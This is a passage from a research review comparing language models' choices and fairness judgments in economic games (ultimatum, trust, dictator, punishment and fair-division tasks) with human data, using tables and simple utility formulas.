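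The low minimum counts somewhat against the idea that the model has absorbed human fairness norms in general. People who offer more tend to demand more. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites one experiment in which responders were more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made themselves, and another in which people who offered more also reported higher minimums. A model that had learned this pattern would ask for much more than $1. The model could still have learned the narrower norm that one should share a windfall evenly, because accepting a bad offer doesn't break that norm.

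There is also a case for models never rejecting offers. A person who turns down $20 gives up money to punish unfairness. Niszczota and Antoniou argue that a machine's rejection lacks this social meaning because it does not enforce a norm. They predicted that people would consider it less appropriate than a human's rejection.

A model's stated minimum may not match how it responds to a particular offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presents every offer below half the pot, for several pot sizes, and asks for a one-word answer, ACCEPT or REJECT. It tests whether emotions such as sadness or disgust, induced beforehand, change rejections as they do in people. It also warns that human-like results may reflect how often the ultimatum game and these emotional effects appear in training data.

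### How much of the sending is trust

In the trust game, a trustor may send money because they expect some of it back, or because they are happy for the trustee to have it. Researchers separate these motives by running a second version in which the trustee still receives triple the amount but cannot return anything. Whatever the trustor sends in this version is generosity, and the difference between the amounts sent in the two versions is a rough measure of trust.

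Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, made this comparison with GPT-4 and several older or smaller models. Each played as 53 invented people with names, ages, jobs and backgrounds, and each had $10 to send. The averages for GPT-4 and for people in an earlier experiment were:

| | Return possible | No return possible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
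| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates repayment as humans do. When nothing could be returned, people sent 40% less and GPT-4 sent 9% less. GPT-4's reduction was only a quarter as large and was at the edge of statistical significance. Most of what looks like trust in GPT-4 is therefore generosity, or reflects a weak response to the changed rule. Llama 2 13B did not send more when a return was possible.

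In one game, the player could take a fixed sum or risk it on a 46% chance of a better outcome. When the outcome depended on another person, 72% of GPT-4's characters took the risk, compared with 21% when it depended on a lottery. Humans showed the same preference less strongly, with 54% taking the risk on another person and 29% on a lottery.

Xie and colleagues also asked the models to state their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing. They took the match between these stated reasons and the amounts sent as evidence that the models were not sending money at random. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that models' written reasoning does not reliably show how they reach their decisions. The comparison between the two versions of the game is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the stated reasons.

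As with dictator gifts, averages don't show how individual answers cluster. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that model trustors mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction of their budget.

Another way to isolate trust is to ask the trustor directly what it expects back. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did this with copies of Qwen3-32B that they had trained on invented documents about people who use AI. The "prosocial" copy's documents described these users as mostly wanting to help others, and the "antisocial" copy's described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. In one test, the partner was an AI user whose last ten exchanges had all been generous. Both copies expected about $15 back if they sent their full $10, but the prosocial copy sent about $8.60 and the antisocial copy only $3.70. A trustor that cared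 only about money should send everything if it expects $15 back for $10. The amount sent is therefore not a reliable measure of what a model expects.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced the partner's decision with a random device. After ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, the antisocial copy sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a device with the same record, although a purely financial calculation would treat the two alike. The prosocial copy sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device.

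The copies did not always respond sensibly to bad records, however. Both sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges, but the prosocial copy sent $4.30 after ten, when it had more evidence that the partner was exploitative. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with another model, OLMo, the prosocial copy again sent more than the antisocial one to an unfamiliar person, although it expected slightly less back.

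### Gratitude or a fixed share

As Fehr and Schmidt's formula showed, repayment can rise with the amount sent without any gratitude. Consider three trustees who start with nothing and face a trustor with $100. One always returns half of what it receives. Another returns whatever makes the final payoffs as equal as possible. The last is grateful, and returns a larger share the more the trustor has risked:

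| Sent | Received | Fixed half | Equaliser | Grateful trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | $30 (50%) | $0 (0%) | $6 (10%) |
| $50 | $150 | $75 (50%) | $50 (33%) | $45 (30%) |
| $100 | $300 | $150 (50%) | $150 (50%) | $150 (50%) |

All three return more dollars as the trustor sends more. Experimenters can tell the fixed half from the other two by the share returned, but only if they vary the amount sent. The trustee's prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) always has an investment of $50, so the answers can show how much a model returns but not whether it reciprocates.

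To tell the equaliser from the grateful trustee, the experimenter has to change who chooses the transfer while keeping the amount the same. For example, a computer could decide how much the trustor sends. The equaliser would still return the same amount, but the grateful trustee would return less because the trustor didn't choose to send the money.

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, ran a test of this sort on GPT-4. One player gave away up to 10 points, the experimenter tripled them, and GPT-4 decided how much of the tripled amount to pass on, either to the giver or, in a second condition, to a stranger who had done nothing for it. GPT-4 passed on about half in both conditions, whatever the amount (the fixed half in the table), with no sign that the giver's kindness mattered. The difference from people is small, because in the original human experiment strangers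 received only slightly less than givers.

The reasons GPT-4 gave were mostly about fairness, trust and reciprocity. Leng and Yuan suggest that its strong concern for fairness may come from alignment training, if the people who rated the model's answers favoured fair ones. This possibility falls between the two main hypotheses, because the model would be following a fairness rule but would have learned it in alignment training rather than pretraining.

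They tested gratitude more directly with games taken from Charness and Rabin. In each, GPT-4 chose between two ways of dividing points, sometimes after the other player had made a choice that helped or hurt it. The percentages suggest about 15 answers per game, so only large differences mean much. GPT-4 chose the option that was better for the other player this often:

| Choice (other player's points, GPT-4's points) | No earlier move | After a kind move | After an unkind move |
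|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) instead of (0, 800) | 87% | 20% | 7% |
| (750, 400) instead of (400, 400) | 87% | 47% | 33% |

GPT-4 was far less generous after a kind move than when the other player had done nothing, although a grateful player should be most generous after a kind move. In the second row, helping would have cost it nothing, and 94% of Charness and Rabin's participants helped after the kind move. Leng and Yuan's text puts GPT-4's figure at about 20%, although their table implies 47%; both are much lower than the human figure. Leng and Yuan describe this as weak positive reciprocity. The fall in generosity in both rows also suggests that any earlier move by the other player, kind or not, made GPT-4 treat the situation less as sharing and more as a strategic game.

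Leng and Yuan also report that GPT-4 had a strong tendency to retaliate by withholding favours, but it would not ordinarily give up points to punish the other player. This agrees with GPT-4o's low minimum. In one game, the other player turned down 750 points each and left GPT-4 to choose between 800 for the other player and 200 for itself, or nothing for either. This amounts to an ultimatum offer of 20% from someone who has just refused an even split. GPT-4 took the 200 points every time. It also never punished the other player when doing so meant giving up only 50 points. GPT-4 did sometimes punish in these games when the prompt said that the other player belonged to a different group.

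Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play repeated trust games against itself in 16 pairs. In 14 of them, the share returned stayed roughly constant from round to round, which they count as a human-like pattern of trust and repayment. The same was true of 9 of 16 pairs for GPT-3.5. But this pattern isn't enough to show reciprocity, because a trustee who returned a fixed share no matter how trusting the other player was would also produce it.

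### Repayment without an assigned character

The characters that Xie and colleagues assigned may have affected the results, since some would be more trusting than others. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) therefore ran trust games without assigned characters in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they used the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini. The sender and the receiver each started with 12 points, and the sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12, which the experimenters tripled. Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 single-round games from each chatbot. The human data came from 82 women who had played the same games in a study of testosterone.

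All three chatbots sent about half of their points, as the women did. They returned more:

| | Share of the receiver's points returned in a single round |
|---|---|
| Women in the earlier study | 17% |
| Claude | 23% |
| Bard | 27% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% |

These percentages are lower than those in most trust games because they include the receiver's own 12 points. If the sender passes on 8 points, the receiver holds 36. The receiver then returns about 6 points at the women's average rate, so the sender loses by trusting, but between 11 and 12 at ChatGPT-4's rate, so the sender gains.

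The larger returns look more like generosity than a response to trust. When the same pair played six rounds, the women returned about 3 percentage points more of their holdings for every 10-point increase in the share the sender sent. The increase was 1 point for Claude, 0.3 for Bard and close to zero for ChatGPT-4.

Part of the women's increase would occur even if they always returned the same fraction of the tripled points. A receiver who always returns half of them gives back 6 of her 24 points when the sender passes on 4, and 18 of 48 when the sender passes on 12. The share of her holdings that she returns rises from 25% to 37.5%, or about 2 percentage points for every additional 10% of the sender's endowment passed on. The chatbots' repayments rose more slowly than they would under this fixed rule.

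As senders, the chatbots did not respond to being repaid as the women did. When the return was 10 points higher, the women sent about 14 points more in the next round. Claude sent about 2 points less, and neither ChatGPT-4 nor Bard changed significantly. In a variant where a die roll could end the game early, ChatGPT-4 began to return slightly more to trusting senders, and Bard began to return less. Ou and colleagues conclude that these occasional adjustments are probably random rather than a stable trait.

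The study's method may have made the chatbots look less responsive than they are. Each chatbot played both sides, producing 30 single-round games or five repeated games per request. A chatbot that writes both players' moves is closer to inventing experimental results than to answering a partner whose choice it can't control. The finding that the chatbots barely reciprocate therefore needs to be tested again with separate players and newer models.

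Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, cover newer models, but mainly study what the models expect a trustee to do. They showed each of 20 models five invented transactions and asked it to predict what fraction the next trustee would return. They then generated five new transactions from that prediction, showed them to the model and repeated the process 30 times. The starting data gradually lose their influence, leaving the model's own expectation. For example, a model might expect returns of 37% and base each prediction one quarter on that expectation and three quarters on the transactions it sees. If the first transactions show returns of 90%, it predicts about 77%, then 67% in the next round, and after ten rounds it is within about 3 points of 37%.

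People return 37.2% of the tripled sum on average. GPT-4.1's predicted returns came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people make. Predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B clustered around two different values.

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 act as the trustee after seeing one earlier transaction. Its expectations predicted its own repayments with a correlation of 0.82, but a formula that started with no expectation and used only the earlier transaction reached 0.79. GPT-4.1 was therefore largely following the precedent it had seen. A precedent can set a norm for people too, but a model that copies the last repayment it saw would be only as generous or mean as that example. The formula also assumes that the share returned does not depend on how much the trustor sends, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's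 behaviour may violate this. Their results can show how much GPT-4.1 repays but not whether it rewards a trustor for taking a larger risk.

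## What models judge to be fair

Yan and colleagues asked their models to predict how much a trustee will return, which is different from saying how much the trustee ought to return. If a dictator keeps $90 of $100, a model can say how appropriate that is, estimate how many people would do it, or decide whether the dictator deserves punishment. One answer doesn't determine the others, since someone can think that keeping $90 is wrong, expect a third of people to do something like it, and still not want to fine any of them.

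### Knowing what people approve of

The best evidence that models know what people consider appropriate comes from outside economic games. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a church service, to produce 555 scenarios. A sample of 555 Americans had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to estimate the average rating of every scenario.

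GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and missed them by a mean of 0.68 points, a smaller error than any of the 555 participants made. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 0.76 points, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87, and each was closer than at least 98% of the participants.

The comparison favors the models, because the participants gave their own opinions in whole numbers while the models estimated an average to two decimals. Someone who sincerely rates reading in church at 9 counts as inaccurate if others disagree, even though they have made no mistake. Rounding the models' estimates made little difference (GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants). A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed the other difference by asking both 320 people and six models to estimate American norms for the same scenarios.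 The models still clearly beat the average person. Asking people to estimate norms is also closer to Krupka and Weber's method, which pays people to guess the most common answer.

The models tend to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church at 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Across all scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging several models' answers removes little of the error.

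Models are much worse at estimating how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. Asking in the local language helped a little.

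When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were very close to their ratings for the United States. A model asked what is fair, without a society being named, may therefore answer with its own picture of American norms. Applying this to these games is an extrapolation, since none of the scenarios involves dividing money, but it matters because average offers vary between places.

### Judging people who help or refuse

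Economists and biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for a system in which people help those with a good reputation and earn their own reputation by helping. Such a system needs a rule for judging the helpers. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2026) tests which rule models use by giving 21 of them 43,200 short stories. In each story, a donor either gives something up to help a receiver or refuses. The prompt includes the reputation that the model supposedly gave the receiver earlier. The model then judges the donor as good or bad, without playing the game itself.

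The stories cover every combination of their elements. Sixteen named people make 240 pairs of donor and receiver, and each pair appears with two actions, two reputations, nine contexts (such as offering money or food) and five wordings, which gives 240 × 2 × 2 × 9 × 5 = 43,200 stories.

All the models except Llama 2 7B broadly agreed about receivers with a good reputation. Helping them is good and refusing is bad. They disagreed about receivers with a bad reputation, and this is also where the four best-known rules in the theory differ:

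| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-Judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image Score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing. They approved of helping a bad person but differed on whether refusing to help one was excusable. Llama 3.3 70B was close to Stern-Judging, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed Image Score with Shunning, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

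The last column comes from a simulated population of 100 agents who meet repeatedly and can help each other. The recipient gains five times what the helper gives up. Some agents always help, some never do and some help only those with a good reputation, and agents tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. All agents adopt the same verdicts and agree on everyone's reputation.

If observers instead form private opinions, the ranking changes. Under Stern-Judging, two observers who disagree about the receiver must also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does, so disagreements spread. Under Image Score, they agree about the donor because only the donor's action counts. With private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts therefore produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, which are close to Image Score, still supported a moderate amount.

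Almost all the models condemned people who refused to help someone in good standing. This is hard to explain by a habit of being agreeable, since an agreeable judge would call nearly everybody good. Still, newer and larger models may be more lenient. Pires and colleagues found that most model families move from Image Score towards Simple Standing as they get newer and larger, and they interpret this as making more use of context. But Simple Standing is also the most lenient of the four rules, so growing leniency would look much the same. GPT-4o sometimes gave a good reputation even to donors who refused to help good people, which Simple Standing does not allow and leniency would explain.

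In an earlier version of the paper, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) also told four models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards Image Score, which condemns every refusal to cooperate. That rule is a sensible choice when opinions are private but a poor one when everyone shares them. The models seem to associate cooperation with condemning refusals, rather than work out which rule would produce the most cooperation.

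### Forecasting what dictators do

A model can understand norms well and still predict behavior poorly, because people often fall short of what they approve of. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) gave GPT-4 the instructions from each of 108 dictator experiments in 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people in that country would choose. In the 94 standard games, people had given 30.6% of the money on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It overestimated giving in 74 of the 94.

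For 41 of these experiments, they could compare whole distributions:

| Dictators who gave | Actual | Predicted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 placed the three peaks in the distribution of gifts correctly but got their heights wrong. The excess of people who give everything contributes most to the error in the average gift. Moving 12 people in every 100 from giving nothing to giving everything raises the average by 12 percentage points, about the size of the whole error.

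GPT-4 overestimated people's generosity even more in less familiar versions of the game. When dictators could also take money from the other player, people on average took the equivalent of 16.7%, while GPT-4 predicted they would give 17.6%. In another set of games, dictators could only give everything or nothing, and the experimenters varied the verb used to describe the choice. When the generous option was to "boost" the other player, 5% of people chose it, but GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. It did correctly predict that people would be most generous when the selfish option was to "steal".

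Capraro and colleagues suggest two causes, a positive bias in the training text or the later training on human feedback. GPT-4's errors fit the second somewhat better. A model that applied the even-split norm to everyone would predict too many people giving half, but GPT-4 predicted too few. It instead predicted too many people giving everything, as one might expect of a model trained to speak well of people. But nobody tested this directly by making the same forecasts with GPT-4's base model.

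These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) found that GPT-4o was still too optimistic about people's generosity across 106 sets of instructions. Newer models can describe the distribution of human choices much better, as Huang and colleagues found when they asked for all the answers at once. Predicting particular choices remains harder. In the same benchmark's multi-round dictator task, the average error was 10.3 for GLM-5.2, 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.2 for DeepSeek V3.2. These averages don't show whether the models expected too much generosity or too little, so it is unclear whether newer models are still too optimistic. At least one is not always so, since GPT-5.2 expected trustees to return less than people do.

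### Paying to punish

Researchers use the third-party punishment game to find out what models think a wrongdoer deserves. An observer sees one player treat another unfairly and can pay to punish the unfair one. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran the game with 1,017 people and four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the human participants.

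In a typical trial, Players 1 and 2 have earned 30 points together, and Player 1 keeps 17 and gives 13. The observer, Player 3, rates how pleasant or unpleasant this feels and how strong the feeling is, both from −100 to 100. Player 3 then receives 10 points and can spend 4 of them to wipe out Player 1's earnings. The three players end with 17, 13 and 10 points if Player 3 accepts the split, and with 0, 13 and 6 if Player 3 punishes Player 1, so Player 2 gains nothing from the punishment. Player 3 then rates the feeling again. The 60 trials cover every combination of six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10, and ten costs of punishing, from 0 to 9 points.

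People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models, by contrast, left an even split alone, punished far more at 16:14, and then stayed at about the same high level up to 20:10. Overall, the odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

The cost of punishing affected the models' decisions less than people's. It had little effect on DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was expensive. The two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than DeepSeek-V3 but less sensitive than people.

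Except for GPT-3.5, the models' reported feelings were also more closely tied to their choices than people's were. The worse a model said it felt, the more likely it was to punish. With the cost held constant, the correlation between pleasantness ratings and punishing was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people.

Liu and colleagues then dropped the emotion questions to see whether reporting a feeling changes the choice. Both people and models punished less without the questions, and the difference was larger for GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than for people. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use something like an emotional state to decide. A simpler explanation is that once a model has written that a split feels like −80, "punish" is the consistent way to continue the text, whether or not any internal state resembles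 anger. For people, Liu and colleagues checked that an unrelated task (plotting the answer to a maths problem on the same kind of grid) did not raise punishment as much, but they did not run this control with the models.

Whatever the role of emotion, the switch at 16:14 suggests that the models apply a rule that, roughly, an uneven split deserves punishment, which fits a learned norm. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves Player 1 with 0 points and Player 2 with 14, which widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14. A judge who only wanted these two to end up equal would therefore leave the split alone. A purely accommodating judge would also leave it alone, since punishing hurts one player and helps nobody.

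*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives a reason for caution about the rule. They ran almost the same 60-trial game with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unequal splits at almost any price, while Qwen2.5 7B rarely punished at all. But their instructions call the model a judge and say that giving exactly $15 of the $30 "may indicate a fair distribution" and that other allocations are "not absolutely fair", so a model that punishes any other split may simply be following the prompt.

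The two studies also got different results for GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues found its punishment rate close to the human average, but Liu and colleagues found it far higher. The studies have two authors in common and use the same design, so the difference probably comes from details such as the prompts, the assigned characters or the small human sample in the first study.

### Why a judge who pays is partly a player

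An observer who declines to pay 9 of their 10 points to punish a split may think the split was fair, or may think it was unfair but not worth 9 points to punish. The choice depends on the cost as well as on the judgment of fairness. Suppose that punishing a 17:13 split is worth v points to the observer, who therefore punishes whenever the cost is below v. With v = 4, the observer punishes at costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and accepts at 5 and above. Observers with v = 10 and v = 20 both punish at every cost, so their choices can't be used to distinguish them.

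A model that punishes at every cost may do so because it puts little value on points it can never spend, not because it judges more harshly than a person. The difference in stakes was small, though, because the human participants' 10 points were worth only 0.1 yuan in total, or 0.01 yuan each. Even so, people became more reluctant to punish as the cost rose.

Trials in which the punisher gives up no points are the closest to asking for a judgment. If a model and a person punish differently in these trials, they differ about what the wrongdoer deserves. A difference that appears only when the punisher must give up more points reflects how much weight each gives to keeping them.

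This also helps with an apparent contradiction. GPT-4o accepts $1 out of $100 as a responder, and GPT-4 would not give up even 50 points to punish another player, yet most of the models in these two studies pay readily to punish somebody who has done them no harm. They are mostly different models, so the comparison is loose. But rejecting a bad offer looks like a decision about one's own money, where the textbook answer is to accept, while a game built around an observer and an offender asks for a ruling. (How closely one model's verdicts match its own choices is a separate matter, which needs the same model in both roles.)

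### Claims to a fair share

*Fair Like Us?* by Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tests what models accept when the goods cannot be split, such as a diamond, a radio or a jacket. The model plays one of four pirates dividing ten items. It is told what each item is worth to it and which items it gets, and it says whether its share is acceptable. For comparison, 150 people answered the same questions. The model is again not purely a judge, because it is judging its own share, although it loses nothing by saying "no".

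Theorists of fair division have several standards for such cases:

- A share is *proportional* if it is worth at least one quarter of the total to the pirate who receives it.
- It is *envy-free* if that pirate would not prefer anybody else's share.
- It is *proportional up to one good* if adding a single item from the others would bring it up to a quarter.
- It is *envy-free up to one good* if removing a single item from each share the pirate envies would end the envy.
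- It meets the *maximin share* if it is worth at least as much as the pirate could guarantee by sorting all the items into four piles and then receiving the worst pile.

In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the model, so a quarter of it is worth $59. The model gets a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30. Its share is proportional because the total, $73, is more than $59. But if another pirate holds items worth $90 to the model, the division isn't envy-free. The weaker standards exist because the strict ones are sometimes impossible to meet. For example, if two people want the same diamond, the one who doesn't get it will be envious.

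People and models rank the standards in much the same order, but most models set the bar higher. The following percentages are for shares that were proportional, proportional up to one good or equal to the maximin share:

| | Acceptable when only one's own share is visible | Acceptable when all shares are visible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 69% |
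| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |

The most advanced reasoning models became less satisfied when they could see the other shares, apparently because they would have preferred one of them. Han and colleagues point out that when no perfectly fair deal exists, a model this strict might turn down an offer that the person it is negotiating for would have accepted.

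In another version, the model could see how much the other pirates valued their own shares and the model's, and could swap its share with one of them. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, all the models swapped in over 80% of cases, while people swapped in fewer than half. When a swap would help the other pirate but leave the player worse off, most models never swapped, but a substantial fraction of people did.

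Han and colleagues see the human swaps as consistent with a concern for others, but some may have been mistakes. People who miss more than half of the swaps that would hurt nobody are probably not comparing the shares very carefully, and could also give up a better share by accident. The models' refusals are clearer. In the dictator game, by contrast, models readily give up value so that someone else gains when the task is to divide $100.

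The wording of the question may explain the difference. In their written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 applied a standard that depended mostly on what the prompt asked. When they saw only their own share and were asked whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it came to a quarter of the total. When asked whether they would like to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. Cook and colleagues' models likewise gave much less when a dictator game looked like a currency trade. These results seem to fit a norm of sharing, which need not apply to a trade, better than a general habit of obliging others, which should carry over to swaps.

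### How people judge a model's splits

Niszczota and Antoniou's 1,153 British raters marked a model down for eight of the eleven dictator splits, those that gave the recipient between £0 and £7 of the £10, but not for the three most generous. On the scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.21 for a gift of £4 and 0.20 for an even split.

Models were rated lower than humans for an even split, which is not greedy, so part of the disapproval may be of letting a machine decide at all. Extra generosity only partly made up for this. For gifts of £8 or more, the ratings for humans and models no longer differed significantly, and nearly twice as many people picked giving away the whole £10 as most appropriate for a model as for a human. But the average rating was highest at £5 for both.

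Another 1,505 people, in the United States, rated how appropriate it is to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. They rated a model's rejection of a human's offer about as appropriate as a human's, contrary to Niszczota and Antoniou's prediction. They were more willing to excuse a human who rejected a model's offer, but the difference was significant only for offers of 60% or more, which almost no human proposer makes.

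## The same model as judge and as player

Niszczota and Antoniou asked people to rate the splits that a model might make. A more direct test would have a model rate every split and then, in a separate conversation, choose one. There seems to be no published experiment in which one model both gives a full set of norm ratings for a dictator, ultimatum or trust game and plays it.

Several studies come close to having the same model judge and play a game about sharing money. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, registered an experiment in which a model divides money without knowing what the other player will receive, although it can find out for free before it chooses. (People sometimes prefer not to find out, because ignorance gives them an excuse to take more.) But human participants, rather than the model, rate how appropriate each choice is. In *Machine Behavior in Relational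 Moral Dilemmas* (2026), the same model answers whether someone who sees wrongdoing should report it, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would, but these dilemmas don't involve sharing money.

Other researchers compare a model's choices with its description of itself, principles it endorses, or its choices in a different kind of task. How much they can learn from these comparisons depends partly on how they measure the difference.

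### Two measures of the gap

Suppose that a model rates all eleven gifts in a $10 dictator game on Krupka and Weber's scale from −1 to 1, with these invented results:

| Gift | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The simplest measure of the player–judge gap is the difference between the gift the model chooses and the gift it rates highest. Here it rates $5 highest, so the gap is $1 if it gives $4 and $5 if it gives the whole $10.

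Compared with the top-rated split, the $4 gift loses 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 rating points and the $10 gift loses 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The $10 gift is five times as far from that split in dollars, but the model rates it slightly higher than the $4 gift.

The distance in dollars shows whether the model gave too little or too much by its own standard, which matters for the helpful default. The points lost show how far the model rated the split it chose below its top-rated split. They are also steadier when two splits have nearly equal ratings, because a tiny change in the ratings can then move the top-rated split by a dollar or more but hardly changes the points lost.

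Researchers should calculate either measure for each answer before averaging. Suppose a model rates a $5 gift highest but gives nothing half the time and $10 the other half. Every answer is $5 away from the top-rated split, and the average loss is 1.2 points. Averaging the answers first would give $5, which looks like a perfect match with the model's ratings.

The wording of the judge question also matters. Krupka and Weber ask raters to match other people's answers, so a model that follows their instructions predicts what people will approve of. It might answer differently if asked what it considers right. A model whose choice as a player departs from the social norm contradicts itself only if it has endorsed that norm.

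### What a gap means when money matters

Even a true gap need not be a contradiction. In Krupka and Weber's formula, a player weighs the value of the money, V, against the norm rating, N:

u = V + γN

If each dollar counts at face value and γ is 2, the invented ratings make keeping everything worth 10 − 0.9 × 2 = 8.2 and splitting evenly worth 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8. This player keeps the $10 and loses 1.8 rating points, the largest possible gap. That is consistent with rating the choice very inappropriate, because the extra $5 outweighs the lower rating.

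A model can't spend the money it keeps. If the dollars are worth nothing to it, V is the same for every gift, so any γ above zero makes the top-rated gift the best choice, and the gap should be zero. The lack of a real stake can therefore explain why a gap is small, but it can't explain why a gap exists. A model that rates $5 highest and gives $2 is either answering as if the dollars mattered to it or applying a different standard when it plays than when it judges.

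Krupka and Weber also found that the weights people put on norms and on money stay fairly constant from one experiment to another, so weights estimated in one game can be used to predict behaviour in the next. A model may be harder to predict in this way if its choices depend on what the prompt implies about other people. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) uses a related formula to work out what to expect from models that try to follow norms. The formula's norm term depends on beliefs as well as behaviour, and the expected rate of cooperation rises with the community's belief in cooperation. The same values can therefore lead to different choices in communities with different beliefs.

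### Why an even split is a poor test

If a model rates giving $5 of $10 highest and also gives $5, there is no gap between its verdict and its choice, but the two may still be unrelated. Half is the fair answer, the obvious compromise and a very common number in writing about these games. A model that answers "half" whenever it has to divide something would therefore always pass the test.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, ran into this problem in a pilot study. The scenarios offered selfish, balanced and generous options, and every model chose the balanced one every time.

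Games in which the fair answer is not half are more informative. Economists already have a suitable design for people, in which two workers compete for a prize, the winner receives all of it, and a spectator with no stake decides how much to pass to the loser. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) models the spectator's decision with two quantities, the share f that the spectator thinks the worker who made less effort deserves and the probability π that the winner made more effort. If the outcome was pure luck, π is one half and the spectator splits the prize evenly. If f is below one half, the loser's share falls as π rises.

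A simple formula with these properties is

loser's share = πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)

With f = 0.2, the loser should get 50% after a coin toss, 26% if the spectator is 90% sure that the winner worked harder, and 20% if the spectator is certain. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which luck and performance together determine what the two workers earn.

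To adapt this for a model, one could first ask it as a judge how two workers should divide $10. Suppose it says that Ann should get $8 and Ben $2, because Ann did most of the work. The model then plays as Ann and, in another conversation, as Ben. The gift to the other worker depends on what drives the model:

| | Gift when playing Ann | Gift when playing Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own verdict | $2 | $8 |
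| Always says half | $5 | $5 |
| Gives to oblige | more than $2 | more than $8 |
| Wants the money | less than $2 | less than $8 |

In an ordinary dictator game, the top two rows would be identical.

### A matched test outside the money games

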